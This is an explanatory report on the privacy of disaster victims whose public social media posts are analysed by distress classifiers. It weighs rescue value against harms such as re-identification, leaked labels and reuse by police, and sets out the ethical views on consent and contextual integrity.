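# Protecting the privacy of distressed people whose public social media posts are analysed

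## What is analysed, by whom and for what

During floods, earthquakes and epidemics, many of the people affected post about them on social media. They report water levels and blocked roads, look for relatives, ask for drinking water, and say that they are afraid or grieving. For more than a decade, researchers have built software that collects these messages and estimates what people feel and need. Emergency services, aid organisations and companies have adopted parts of it.

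A distress classifier is software that labels a public post, or a whole account, as showing fear, grief, despair or urgent need. A public post is a social media message that anyone can read without the author's approval. The classifier's output about one post or account is a distress label, which adds information the author did not publish. For example, someone who writes "third night upstairs and the water isn't moving" has published a remark about a flood. If the software labels the post "in despair", the author may have good reason to keep that label from an employer or an insurer.

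### From a post to a map

Most systems follow similar steps. Software collects posts, discards the irrelevant ones, classifies the rest by emotion or need, works out which place each one concerns and maps the results. A person then looks at the map and responds, for example by sending a boat, moving a counselling team or answering a rumour.

Collection usually starts with a search for keywords, hashtags or posts near a given place. Keyword searches return many irrelevant posts. *DisImpact* (2026), a project that measures the physical and social effects of disasters, classifies every post as relevant or irrelevant because "hurricane" also retrieves posts about the Miami Hurricanes football team. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026), a system for rapid damage assessment, uses a cruder filter. It started with about 24 million tweets from the time of Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, and kept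 those with at least one word from an "allow" list ("flood", "trapped", "help") and no word from a "block" list. This left 458,453 tweets, or 1.9%. The block list is meant to remove music promotion, advertising, politics and sport. It also contains "love", "heart" and "tears", so the filter would reject "trapped upstairs, mum in tears, please help". That may do little harm when estimating damage, but a system looking for grief would lose much of its evidence before the classifier ran.

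The older method of classifying posts uses a lexicon, a list of words with emotional scores that the software looks up and adds together. Machine learning instead fits a model to posts that people have labelled. With a large language model, the builder can describe the categories in a written instruction. The categories may be as coarse as positive, negative and neutral, or as specific as fear, denial or a shortage of food.

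Working out which place a post describes is difficult. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) describes a study of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, in which damage reports were useful only once the researchers could tie them to a place, and most posts carried no precise coordinates. The software therefore has to infer the place, often from the text. A post may name several places, as when someone safe in one town writes about parents whose street is flooded in another. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) uses language models to pick out the affected place. For privacy, this step deserves as much attention as the emotional label, because the system may add a location that the post's author left out.

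### A population's mood and one person's rescue

The same steps serve two purposes that need different safeguards. One is to estimate how a population feels, such as which districts are most afraid or whether grief is rising, and to decide where to send counsellors. The other is to find one person who needs rescue or care. District estimates don't require names, so a system that produces them can discard identities early, and one wrong label among hundreds barely changes the result. A system for finding individuals has to keep identities because a rescue crew can't act without an address, and one missed message can lead to a death. Protection in that case depends on who sees the identities, for what purpose and for how long.

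Under *Privacy Act of 1974* (2016), an official notice from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), staff in the agency's watch centres search public posts by keyword to follow an emergency and generally do not seek personal information. The notice makes an exception for "in extremis" situations, where someone may die. Staff may then collect a name, username, phone number, location and details of physical condition, pass them to first responders, and afterwards redact them from FEMA's own reports. Nextgov/FCW's *FEMA tunes into social media for operations* (2016) gives the agency's examples of a family under the rubble of a collapsed building and people on a roof in a flood. FEMA did not intend the scheme as a "virtual 911" (the American emergency number). People read the posts, without a distress classifier, and FEMA ruled out using predictive software on the feed.

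Volunteers in Turkey built the second kind of system in February 2023, within hours of earthquakes that killed more than 42,000 people. Survivors were posting screenshots of messages with their addresses and what they needed. Hugging Face's *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time* describes how the volunteers' software turned each image into text, extracted a name, a telephone number and an address, and saved them in a database for the authorities. Another model extracted addresses from tweets, and a geocoding service converted them into coordinates, which were shown on a map for search teams. The volunteers tuned the part that recognised needs, such as food and shelter, to miss as few as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. The system was built to extract direct identifiers, the details that identify a person by themselves, and the map would be useless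 without them.

Rescuers need a tool that can both recognise a call for help and extract the details in it, but software gets the details wrong more often. *Tweets Under the Rubble* (2023), which presents a similar tool for missing and trapped people, reports F1 scores of up to 98.3 for recognition and 84.3 for extraction. An F1 score is a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

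Data analysed to monitor a population can also be used to single out individuals. A health office that maps fear by district often holds the underlying table, which has one label per account, and nothing technical stops an employee from looking up a particular account in it.

### Who runs these systems

University researchers publish most of what is known about these analyses. Emergency services are also interested in social media posts because they rarely have enough people to gather information in the field, according to Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) in *Engage and Mobilize! Understanding Evolving Patterns of Social Media Usage*. In Germany, control rooms can request help from the Virtual Operations Support Team, a unit of trained volunteers who monitor social media from home. The Federal Agency for Technical Relief has run the team since 2016, and it now has over 60 members, according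 to *Social Media in Civil Protection and Disaster Management*, published by the German disaster-reduction committee, DKKV.

Humanitarian bodies share the results. After the Turkish earthquakes, the Qatar Computing Research Institute published *Türkiye Earthquake (Twitter data)* (2023), with separate spreadsheets of help requests, shelter requests and missing-person reports, on a public site for humanitarian data.

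Companies also sell this analysis. Dataminr advertises an alert product that draws on more than a million public sources, including social media, and says Oklahoma's emergency department used it during the tornadoes of April 2024. Buyers tend to want such products to fit their existing systems. Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, reports that FEMA would have had to pay $16 million to $25 million to rebuild parts of its crisis management system and chose to move it to a vendor's cloud service instead. If that pattern holds, distress analysis will often be one feed in a larger shared system, where more people can see it than its designers intended. Finally, social media platforms hold the posts and set the terms on which everyone else may collect them.

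### How much of this has worked in a live crisis

Müller, Tomczyk and Fiedrich reviewed 179 peer-reviewed studies that had used social media to gauge mental health or emotion in 267 crises, in *Analyzing Social Media to Infer Mental Health Status and Affective States* (July 2026). Lexicons were the most common method, used in 87 studies. Another 47 studies used machine learning, 25 combined the two, 14 had people code the posts by hand, and a few did not state their method. Few studies used a psychological theory of what they were measuring, and few had consulted the emergency managers who were supposed to use the results.

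Every one of the studies was retrospective. Not one analysed posts in real time during a crisis.

That finding limits what anyone can claim about operational benefit. A researcher working afterwards has the complete set of posts, knows which hashtags caught on, and can adjust a word list until the output looks right. *CrisiSense-RAG* arrived at its block list this way, but a control room on the first night has none of these advantages. A high score on old posts shows only that the software's labels matched those assigned by people. It doesn't show whether responders would have learned anything they didn't already know from phone calls and river gauges, or whether anyone would have got help sooner. This matters for privacy because reading distressed people's posts is usually justified by the promise of saving lives, which is still a hypothesis for emotion classifiers.

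Some systems have nevertheless run live, outside the studies that the review counted. The Turkish map was one, though Hugging Face does not report how many people were found through it. The best-documented case is from the flood of July 2021 in Wuppertal, a German city of about 360,000, which *Social Media Analytics by Virtual Operations Support Teams in disaster management* (2022) reconstructs from the volunteers' files. Twenty-two analysts searched eight platforms, partly by hand and partly with software that estimates where a tweet comes from. They judged 536 posts relevant and sorted them by topic and urgency, and a liaison officer took the urgent ones directly to the decision-makers. Thirty posts concerned psychosocial needs and four were requests for help, while the control room received 4,973 emergency calls over 24 hours.

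Six months later the researchers surveyed the nine decision-makers who had worked with the team. On a five-point scale, they agreed strongly that the information had improved their picture of the situation (4.78 on average) and less strongly that it had sped up their decisions (3.89). The survey is real evidence that they used the information but weak evidence that it helped, because it covered only nine people, made no comparison with a control room that lacked the team, and had a first author who volunteers in the team. Trained people sorted the posts, so we can infer little from it about an automatic distress classifier.

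Four requests for help would be little to gain from reading a city's posts, but Wuppertal may be a poor guide to places where the phone system fails. During Hurricane Harvey, callers overwhelmed the emergency lines and many turned to social media. Claims Journal (2018), an insurance trade publication, cites Rice University research that found responders missed more than 5,200 rescue requests on social media. That number is evidence of a need, but it does not establish whether software would have found those requests in time or whether there were boats to send. An earlier review by Müller, Bach and Fiedrich, *Social Media Analysis in Sudden Onset Disasters* (2024), concluded that empirical evidence was lacking on how reliable such data are and how to prepare them for decision-makers.

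The newest tools are more capable but have much the same gap. In November 2026, Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* described a large language model that sorts posts by type of event, by whether they are informative and by the kind of humanitarian information they contain. The team wants to turn it into a conversational assistant for emergency staff, but it is still under development and nobody has deployed it in an active disaster. *DisImpact*, from May 2026, goes beyond physical damage to label posts about job loss, housing insecurity, hate speech and the unequal suffering of vulnerable groups. These categories give relief planners more information than a "negative" label does, but they also reveal more about the people who wrote the posts.

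### An invented flood

In an invented example, a river floods a region of 25 districts for ten days, and 12,000 accounts in the region post publicly about it. Each account belongs to one district, with an average of 480 accounts per district, though some districts are far smaller than others. Every day, a distress classifier processes each account's posts and either flags the account as distressed or leaves it unflagged. This produces up to 120,000 daily labels over the ten days, which the regional health office can condense into 250 totals, one per district per day. The health office wants these totals to decide where to place its counselling teams, while the rescue control room wants to hear about anyone who is trapped.

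In *Content analysis of multi-annual time series of flood-related Twitter (X) data*, Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,287 German-language posts about floods, dating back to 2014. This would be a fairly large data set for one flood.

A row in the health office's table might contain a username, the district number, the text of the posts and a flag on days three to six. If an analyst replaces the username with "account 4117", the row becomes pseudonymised data, meaning that a code replaces the direct identifier but further information can still link the row to a person. The office may have kept the list that matches codes to usernames. Even if it deletes the list, the author may mention in the posts that they run a bakery and live beside the old bridge. These details are indirect identifiers, which single someone out only in combination with others, and in a small district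 two may be enough. Working out from the row who account 4117 is would be re-identification.

Data are anonymous when nobody can tie them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. The number of flagged accounts in the whole region on day four would normally be anonymous, but the number for a single district might not be. If only one account in the smallest district posted that day and the published total is one, any neighbour who saw the post can tell that its author was flagged. Removing usernames does not prevent this kind of leak. Differential privacy is meant to limit it by setting a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can affect a published result.

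## How analysing a public post can harm its author

In the invented flood, the health office's software can harm authors even though anyone could already read their posts. It gathers scattered posts in one place, where a stranger can find an author without having heard of them. It also attaches details that the author left out, such as a distress label or an inferred location. The copy may remain after the author deletes the original, and it may reach people the author never had in mind.

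The builder should list the possible harms before anyone writes the collection software, while it is still possible to decide not to store usernames or text at all. For each harm, the builder names who could cause it, what that person would need and what the author would lose. The second entry is the most useful because the builder can often withhold what that person would need. For the invented flood, the list might look like this.

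| Harm | Who could cause it | What they need | What the author loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rescue plea stays on a public map | Whoever runs the map, and anyone who copies it | A link to the map | Control over an address, a phone number and relatives' health details |
| Burglary, fraud or harassment | A thief, a scammer or a hostile stranger | Contact details and a sign that the household is away or desperate | Property, money or safety |
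| A distress label reaches someone with power over the author | An employer, insurer, lender or relative | The label and enough detail to recognise the author | Work, cover, credit or trust |
| Police or immigration officers reuse the data | An agency that shares the feed or asks for a copy | A username or location | Liberty, residence or the confidence to ask for help |
| The label is wrong | The builder, and anyone who acts on the output | A decision that depends on the label | Help that goes elsewhere, or peace after an unwanted visit |
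| The post exposes someone who never posted | The author, then everyone who copies the post | A name, photograph or family tie | Privacy, with no post of their own to delete |
| Nobody reads a plea | The control room | Nothing beyond inattention | Possibly a life |

A list like this records what could happen. The evidence that it does happen is strong for some rows and missing for others.

### Rescue pleas and the relatives in them

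During Hurricane Harvey, people published the details that a rescue crew needs. Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, bought tweets about the storm from a data company and found 1,865 that asked for rescue. Of these, 1,667 gave a full address, 1,230 described the people in need, for instance by age or physical condition, and 1,138 did both, publicly linking a household's location to facts about the people inside. The share with an address (89%) is probably higher than among rescue pleas in general, because the researchers searched only for tweets containing a local postcode.

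When the researchers printed examples, they replaced street names and house numbers but kept the rest of the wording, most of the postcodes and, in one case, a first name. In *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) warn that readers can trace direct quotations in public datasets back to their author.

The same thing happened in Turkey in February 2023. Middle East Eye's *Turkey earthquake* describes a trapped man who posted his address and wrote an hour later that he and his mother were out, though his father had been less fortunate. The political scientist Kagan Sarikaya and his team collected such addresses, marked them on a map and shared it on Twitter. Elci (2023), in *Turkey-Syria earthquakes*, reported that the volunteers behind a larger map, afetharita.com, would pass the data to relevant institutions and take it off the website once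 it no longer helped the search. But they had also given the data to aid organisations and could not take back copies that others had made. *Disaster Response through Social Sensing*, a part of *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026), describes larger-scale work by other teams. Their software searched about two million tweets that mentioned particular provinces or districts, looking for missing people, shelter requests and calls for help.

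These accounts document that addresses were exposed on a map, but none reports whether anyone came to harm as a result.

Many of the people exposed had posted nothing. The New Arab reported that after the earthquakes, Syrians published photographs of missing relatives and descriptions of where they were last seen, which Facebook groups and local media then shared. The article gives one missing man's name, age, trade and home city, and says he had fled Syria during the war. His uncle had good reason to want this information to spread, but if the nephew is alive, he cannot withdraw it by deleting a post of his own.

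In *Don't be a Victim During a Pandemic!*, Sharma, Karunanayake and colleagues (2022) analysed a collection of tweets about COVID-19 and found a man who had disclosed how far along his wife's pregnancy was. Replacing his username with a code would do little to protect her privacy if the text of his tweet were left unchanged.

### Fraud, burglary and harassment

Criminals exploit disasters. DShield's security bulletin *Earthquake in Turkey and Syria* warned that scammers might target people with links to the region, for example by asking for money on behalf of a relative. After Hurricane Harvey, FEMA (2017) told people who received calls about their flood insurance to hang up and contact their insurer directly. Turkish police closed 81 phishing sites that posed as earthquake charities, according to Bianet's *Arrests over social media posts about quakes rise to 43*.

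None of this shows that a criminal picked a victim by reading public posts. The fake charities were after donors, and a caller with an insurance story can dial any number in a flooded area. There is also no burglary or campaign of harassment in the accounts of the Turkish and Texan rescue pleas. A builder should still take the risk seriously and think about which details make a crime easier. A thief can see from the road which houses are empty, but details that are harder to get, such as a phone number, a relative's name or the fact that an elderly person is alone, would help a scammer pose as a friend.

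### A label in the wrong hands

The works considered here contain no case in which a distress label reached an employer, an insurer or a family member, but it is easy to describe how a label could cause harm. In the invented flood, a lender who saw the row for account 4117 could recognise the baker who lives beside the old bridge and read four flagged days as a sign of instability, when the baker had only been frightened while the river was rising. The baker would not know that the label existed, and so could not object to it.

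Researchers already attach many such inferences to disaster posts. *Coping in Crisis* (Çakıcı, 2026) studied 1,037,663 Turkish tweets from the month after the earthquakes. Software had scored each tweet for emotion, ideology and welfare, and estimated the author's gender and age group. Çakıcı's classifier then recorded whether the tweet showed practical problem-solving, emotional coping or "meaning-making", which covers moral, religious and political interpretations of the disaster. Çakıcı studies the population and explicitly rejects using the corpus for surveillance, but each score is attached to a single tweet, so the records carry the same risk as the health office's table. *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (2026), a review of 203 papers, examines the risk that models used for emotion detection and other tasks infer sensitive attributes or identities.

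### When police and immigration agencies read the same posts

The day after the Turkish earthquakes, police announced that they had detained four people over "provocative" posts meant to spread fear and panic. The News International reported this alongside many online complaints that no rescue teams had come. By 13 March, according to Bianet, police had identified 1,165 social media users and begun legal action against 730 of them. They had detained 173, and courts had arrested 43.

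Neither report suggests that police got a name from a rescue map or an emotion classifier. The danger comes from the mix of grief and anger in the posts. Çakıcı writes that people often expressed both in one sentence, and anger was most closely associated with the meaning-making label. A table built to show counsellors how people were coping would therefore also help an official find those who blamed the state. A developer of afetharita.com told Elci that state institutions could have the site's data if they asked. The offer was sensible during a rescue, but the volunteers had no obvious way to control what an institution did with the data afterwards.

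In the United States, a programme that began by monitoring social media after a disaster was later used more widely. The Department of Homeland Security's *Haiti Social Media Disaster Monitoring Initiative* (2010) is a privacy assessment dated nine days after the Haitian earthquake. NBC Bay Area's *Homeland Security office OKs efforts to monitor social media* lists Haiti, the Vancouver Winter Olympics and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as pilots for what became a continuing search for emerging threats. In February 2012 EPIC, a privacy organisation that had sued for the programme's documents, told Congress that analysts had instructions to look for criticism of the department. EPIC's reading rests on official documents, but it is an opponent's, since EPIC wanted the programme suspended. The case is good evidence that a programme's purpose can widen, but it doesn't show that any Haitian survivor's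 post ended up in an investigation.

Some programmes monitor public posts for more than one purpose from the start. US Customs and Border Protection looks for both natural disasters and threats to its staff and buildings, according to *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019).

Fear of such reuse can do harm even if the reuse never happens. The Texas Tribune's *Immigration authorities seek to soothe fears about Hurricane Harvey rescues* (2017) reported that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, denied rumours that it was enforcing immigration law during rescue missions. But The Intercept (2017) found that ICE would decide case by case how to respond when local police reported serious criminals at relief sites, and that border checkpoints would operate for as long as the highways stayed open. Thousands of immigrants in Houston were afraid to ask the government for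 help, and many turned to churches instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fear of being deported turns immigrant hurricane victims to churches for help*.

That fear concerned government help in general, and it is not known whether it also kept people from posting pleas for help. A fear of posting would be easier to understand now. *Stop the Chill* (2026), an advocacy article from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2025 call by ICE for contractors to monitor social media sentiment with AI. The call did not concern disaster data, but people who post pleas during a disaster cannot know which agency is reading them.

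### When the label is wrong

An inaccurate label can harm someone whether or not it leaks. Çakıcı's classifier got all three coping labels right for only 32 of 75 test tweets, before Çakıcı ran it on more than a million. The annotators, three people and a language model, had themselves agreed only moderately on what counted as meaning-making. A national trend may absorb such errors, but a single author may get a visit they did not want or miss one they needed. (How often individual alerts are wrong matters most for live rescue systems.)

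Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Kraft and Usbeck cite research in which hate speech detectors overestimated the toxicity of sentences in African-American Vernacular English. A distress classifier might also misread the dialect, though research on hate speech detectors can't establish that. Such errors could affect people who need rescue. In Zou and colleagues' data on Houston and the neighbouring Beaumont area, among neighbourhoods that sent rescue requests on Twitter, those with larger African American populations tended to send more per household, as did those with lower incomes and lower employment.

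### What distress changes

There is less evidence than commonly assumed that people in danger disclose more, think less about who is reading, and later regret or delete what they wrote.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring disclosure. They analysed about ten million English-language tweets about COVID-19 from four countries and concluded that people shared more about their personal situation during lockdown. But their estimate of the average risk that one sensitive tweet would identify its author rose only from 94% before lockdown to 95% during it. The tweets from before lockdown were also about the pandemic, so the study has no baseline from ordinary life. The clearest support for the claim that people disclose more in an emergency is that few would otherwise publish their address together with a relative's medical condition.

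Many people who post rescue pleas do seem to think about their audience. More than half of the pleas that Zou and colleagues studied mentioned at least one other account, most often the Houston police, television stations and volunteer rescuers. Someone who tags a television station has thought about the audience and wants a large one. Çakıcı likewise cautions that people perform and censor themselves online even under stress. But a person stranded on a roof can't reasonably work out who might hold the message in five years, or refuse to post it for that reason.

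If disaster victims later deleted their posts, it would often be too late. Kraft and Usbeck explain that people download and share collections of crisis posts, train models on them and quote them in publications, so withdrawing one post from every copy is hardly feasible. None of these studies counted how many victims later deleted their posts.

### Three ways to criticise a system

Kate Crawford and Megan Finn's 2015 critique of crisis data, which Kraft and Usbeck summarise, covers more than privacy. Their "ontological" objection concerns what counts as the disaster, since posting peaks at dramatic moments but the effects last much longer. Finn had made the related point in a 2013 talk that a crisis reflects how well a social and economic system copes with an unusual event, according to the notes in Snurb.info's *Critical Questions for Research into the Uses of Social Media*. The "epistemological"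 objection is that posts are a poor record even of the dramatic moments, because recommendation systems influence what people see and share, users exaggerate, and some accounts are bots.

Both objections matter for privacy because they reduce the benefit that is supposed to justify the exposure. If despair sets in a month after the flood, when few people still use the hashtag, a survivor gains little from the analysis of their posts in the first week.

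Their ethical objection is that analysts collect personal statements when people are especially vulnerable, and that consent must not give way to "the greater good". Applied strictly, this would stop a control room from reading a plea for help until its author had agreed, which would be absurd if the author had tagged the police. The plea is good evidence that its author wants rescuers to read it and act. The objection is much stronger against the health office's table of labels, because someone who mentions being frightened has not made that request.

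Kraft and Usbeck extend the critique to machine learning. They identify six risks: unrepresentative data, misinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms, a lack of tools for most languages, and models whose decisions nobody can trace. Their example for privacy is a system that mapped the 2015 Chennai flood by converting place names in tweets into coordinates. The people who wrote the tweets named those places to alert readers, and it is doubtful that they agreed to the conversion.

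Some of the remedies conflict with each other. Publishing the training data lets outsiders check a model for bias, but it also spreads the posts further. Kraft and Usbeck want developers to give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, which may mean collecting more data from the people with the most to lose. They accept that there is no standard solution and that abandoning a project must remain an option. Because theirs is a position paper, it gives reasons for concern but no estimate of how often each harm occurs.

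The most detailed checklist comes from Beadle, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, who reviewed 601 papers that used social media data to study security topics. They adapted the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy into 11 risks, which Bentham's Gaze's *A Privacy Framework for Research Using Social Media Data* explains one by one. The risks follow the data through a project:

- **Collection.** *Surveillance* means recording and storing posts beyond the purpose their authors had in mind.
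- **Processing.** *Aggregation* here means combining data from several platforms, which allows more sensitive inferences. (Statisticians use the same word for reporting group totals, which usually protects people.) *Identification* means linking the data to a person. *Insecurity* is careless storage, and *exclusion* is leaving people no say over their own data.
- **Dissemination.** *Disclosure* draws attention to something private, and *increased accessibility* keeps it available for years. *Blackmail* becomes possible once embarrassing material circulates. *Distortion* gives a false impression of a person or community.
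- **Invasion.** *Intrusion* disturbs an online community. *Decisional interference* affects how people deal with one another or with the platform.

In the invented flood example, these categories include harms that a list of likely culprits misses. An unencrypted laptop in the health office is a case of insecurity, and it could expose 12,000 accounts without anyone intending harm. Exclusion covers the baker who never learns of the label. If residents stop posting because they have heard about the classifier, that is arguably decisional interference.

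Only 35% of the papers that Beadle and colleagues reviewed mentioned how the researchers had handled data anonymisation, availability or storage. Some of the other researchers may have protected their data without reporting it, but readers can't tell which.

### The cost of a missed plea

All 11 risks come from using the data, but a control room also has to consider the harm of leaving it unread. Houston's emergency line normally took about 8,000 calls a day, but during Hurricane Harvey it received more than 56,000 in 15 hours. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that local police and fire crews rescued only 3,000 of the 10,000 residents who needed rescue. They also cite a survey of 195 people who had asked for rescue on Twitter, 91% of whom found it very or extremely useful, though the survey could not include anyone who had died waiting.

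Middle East Eye reported that people living nearby rescued one family in Turkey after thousands of users retweeted its plea within an hour. Publicity saved the family, and a system that showed its address only to official crews might have been slower. When the government blocked Twitter two days after the earthquakes, rescue operations that relied on it stopped, the programmer Sedat Kapanoğlu told Elci. The developers of afetharita.com said they did not know how many lives their map had saved.

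While someone is trapped, the chance of saving them outweighs nearly every harm in the table, and the author has usually made the same judgement by posting. This justifies reading the post, passing the address to anyone who can reach it and, if official crews are overwhelmed, sharing it widely. This justification weakens as soon as the person is safe, because sharing the address can still expose them when they no longer need rescue.

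The health office has less reason to keep usernames than the control room has to hold an address until the crew reports back. Sending counsellors to the wrong district would be a real loss, but the office can choose a district from daily totals. A post that suggests suicide is closer to a rescue plea, and someone may have to know who wrote it. For the rest of the 12,000 accounts, the control room's reason does not justify keeping usernames beside distress labels.

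## Deciding whether people would accept the use of their posts

The health office in the invented flood needs only daily totals, but its software has to read posts from 12,000 accounts to produce them. Even if the law and the platform allow this, the office still has to decide whether it should do it. *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers must do more than comply with legal terms, because a lawful use can still leave people feeling spied on.

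People tend to hold one of three views on when public posts may be studied. Some regard a public post as a publication that anyone may study. Others think a post should be used only in ways that suit the setting in which the author posted it, and a third group thinks the author must agree first. Suppose that on day four the baker from account 4117 posts "third night upstairs and the water isn't moving". The baker tags nobody and asks for nothing, and the classifier flags the account for distress.

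### A public post as published text

If a post is a publication, like a novel, its author chose to make it public, and others may read, count and criticise it without permission. Some of the British ethics committee members in Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick's (2018) *From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"* held this view. One of them said that adults are responsible for what they post and can't claim they didn't know it was public. There is also a civic argument, because researchers who needed everyone's consent could hardly document, for example, how residents judged the government's response to a flood. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya want researchers to accept more responsibility for the people they study, but they grant in *Privacy in Public?* that an accurate record of online speech can be a public good.

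Defenders of this view often make a weak comparison between social media and a public park, where a researcher may watch people without asking. In the University of Kentucky's *Data Debacle*, researcher Nicholas Proferes replies that he can walk away from someone he sees observing him in a park, whereas Twitter is "a one-way mirror". Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya add that spoken words fade and a speaker can see who is listening. An online record keeps the exact words but not their circumstances, and it can spread far beyond the audience the author intended, a problem known as context collapse.

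If the baker's post is published text, the health office may read it. The flag is harder to justify this way, because the baker never published it. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya make the same point about patterns across many posts or clicks. They cite a 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues, whose models predicted sexual orientation from volunteers' Facebook likes with 88% accuracy. People who let others see their likes have not published their sexual orientation.

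### Whether the use fits the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory for cases where the distinction between "public" and "private" is too crude. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she holds that people must gather and share information in ways that suit the context it comes from and follow that context's norms. A doctor may properly pass on a patient's remark to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. These norms also apply in public places, and Nissenbaum argues that public surveillance can violate privacy and amount to injustice, "even tyranny".

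Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes privacy norms with five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes from sender to recipient. Here they are for the baker's post.

| Parameter | The post | The row in the health office's table | The district total |
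|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The baker | Software that copied the post | The health office |
| Recipient | Followers, neighbours and passers-by | Health office staff | Whoever places the counselling teams |
| Subject | The baker | The baker | Everyone counted in the district |
| Information type | A remark about a night in a flood | A distress label | A number |
| Transmission principle | Anyone may read and reply | Copied and stored without the baker's knowledge | Shared to plan help |

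The row differs from the post in everything except its subject. These differences are a warning, but they don't make the row unacceptable by themselves, because Nissenbaum intends the theory to justify some new flows of information as well as to reject others. Neighbours read flood posts partly to find out who needs help, and sending counsellors to the right district serves much the same purpose, while passing the row to a lender does not. The total also serves that purpose without storing a claim about the baker, so there is a good case for producing it and a poor one for keeping the row.

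*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes the theory as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. But the theory works best where norms are settled, as they are in a doctor's surgery. A flood hashtag brings together neighbours, journalists, officials and strangers, who may expect different things, so an analyst can choose whichever norm permits the project. The theory also has difficulty with data that seem to mean nothing. Nissenbaum notes that bare GPS coordinates can escape its privacy norms entirely. An office could collect coordinates during the flood as harmless numbers and work out a month later which were homes.

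### Asking the author first

Those who insist on consent argue that whoever wrote a post has the right to decide whether it is used. One committee member in Hibbin and colleagues' interviews compared using posts without asking to publicising a private conversation from a staff canteen. Another said it felt like covert research, because people didn't know they were being studied.

*Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media* (Golder, Scantlebury and Christmas, 2019) provides the most troubling evidence for this view. The study asked members of patient forums about researchers who search posts for drug side effects. One member had been severely paranoid and could reach others with the same illness only through the forum. This person would very probably not have posted if they had known that researchers might be reading. If people would have avoided an analysis had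 they known about it, the analysis depends on their not knowing, however useful the results.

Under a strict consent rule, the health office could not store the baker's sentence until the baker agreed. The rule would protect the baker from the label, but it would also exclude everyone who never answered, so the office would learn little about the district. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) raises a deeper problem, which is that systems of notice and consent assume people can understand everything relevant to the choice when they make it, and the baker could hardly do that on a third night upstairs.

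Consent is the right standard for printing the baker's words or studying the baker as an individual. Requiring it for a district total would mean the office had to contact the baker, which it doesn't need to do to produce the total.

### What users accept

Arguments about settings and norms depend on what people expect, and researchers can ask them. For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) held five two-hour focus groups in the western United States. The 26 participants used Twitter, and 16 reported a diagnosis of depression. Most accepted the use of public tweets to estimate how common depression is, provided the results were anonymous and covered large groups. One woman compared this use to fluoride in drinking water, which individuals can't refuse but which she thought did more good than harm.

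Participants were more uneasy about software that could single out a person. One said that a message suggesting she was feeling low might make her feel worse, and another described the stigma he still faced in his own family. Samaritans Radar, a charity's app that checked the tweets of a user's contacts for signs of suicidal thinking, had already prompted similar concerns. Others saw benefits in individual monitoring, and many liked the idea of a therapist tracking a consenting patient's mood between appointments.

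Some of this acceptance rested on mistaken beliefs. Participants thought that deleting old tweets removed them for good, that nobody could reach tweets too old to scroll back to, or that having few followers kept them obscure. Someone who accepts monitoring on that basis hasn't accepted everything the analyst intends to do. Acceptance also depended on who wanted access. One woman would have given researchers free access but the government none. The health office is part of government, so it can't assume that goodwill towards university researchers extends to it.

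Golder and colleagues found a similar pattern among 47 people, through 24 interviews, a focus group of three and online discussions with 20 forum members. Most supported using posts to detect side effects, particularly if the public would benefit and nobody was doing it for profit. They had little objection to a count, such as 63 people reporting insomnia after taking a drug. They were less willing to accept direct quotations that someone could trace with a search engine, and suggested that researchers ask permission to use these or paraphrase them. One interviewee and three forum members opposed any research use. These numbers are too small to compare the groups reliably, but the forum members were closest to the people whose posts such research uses.

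Neither study can show what share of the public would agree. Broader surveys have given conflicting answers, and Mikal and colleagues cite one in which nearly 60% of users opposed research with social media data. This may be partly because general questions leave people to imagine the details. According to the University of Kentucky, Proferes and Fiesler found that attitudes depended on the topic, on whether researchers took one tweet or a user's whole history, and on whether they named the user.

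*Exploring the Views of Young People*, a 2025 survey that included people with a history of self-harm, found mostly positive views of mental health research. But respondents were less willing to share their social media data than their health records, because they considered social media more personal. Those with and without a history of self-harm did not differ significantly. Public posts may therefore be more sensitive than medical data, at least to these respondents.

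None of these studies was about emergencies. The closest evidence comes from *Renouncing Privacy in Crisis Management?* (Aldehoff, Dankenbring and Reuter, 2019), a representative survey of 1,024 people in Germany. Faced with an imminent threat, 63% would give the authorities access to addresses and 67% to telephone numbers, which could help rescuers find people, but only 27% would give access to the content of chats or calls. Respondents also wanted the authorities to be open about what they collected. The questions were about private data, so the survey does not show that people would object to the analysis of public posts.

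People who ask for help online expect someone to read their posts. In an older American Red Cross survey of 1,058 adults, reported in EHS Today's *Red Cross*, 69% said that emergency responders should monitor social media so they could send help quickly. This supports the control room's use of posts much more than the health office's.

Both surveys asked the general public to imagine an emergency, and none of the studies here asked disaster survivors whether they would accept the use of their posts. Someone who has waited on a roof for rescue might be more willing to let software read their posts, or might be angry to learn that it had labelled them as distressed while no help came.

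### How ethics committees disagree

Universities leave such decisions to ethics committees, whose members are no more united than users are. Hibbin and colleagues approached 63 committee members and interviewed 19, from 13 British universities. Most of those with little experience of social media research wanted consent for all such research, while seven took the "fair game" view. At least one member held both opinions. Members agreed more about password-protected sites, where 17 of the 19 thought researchers needed consent.

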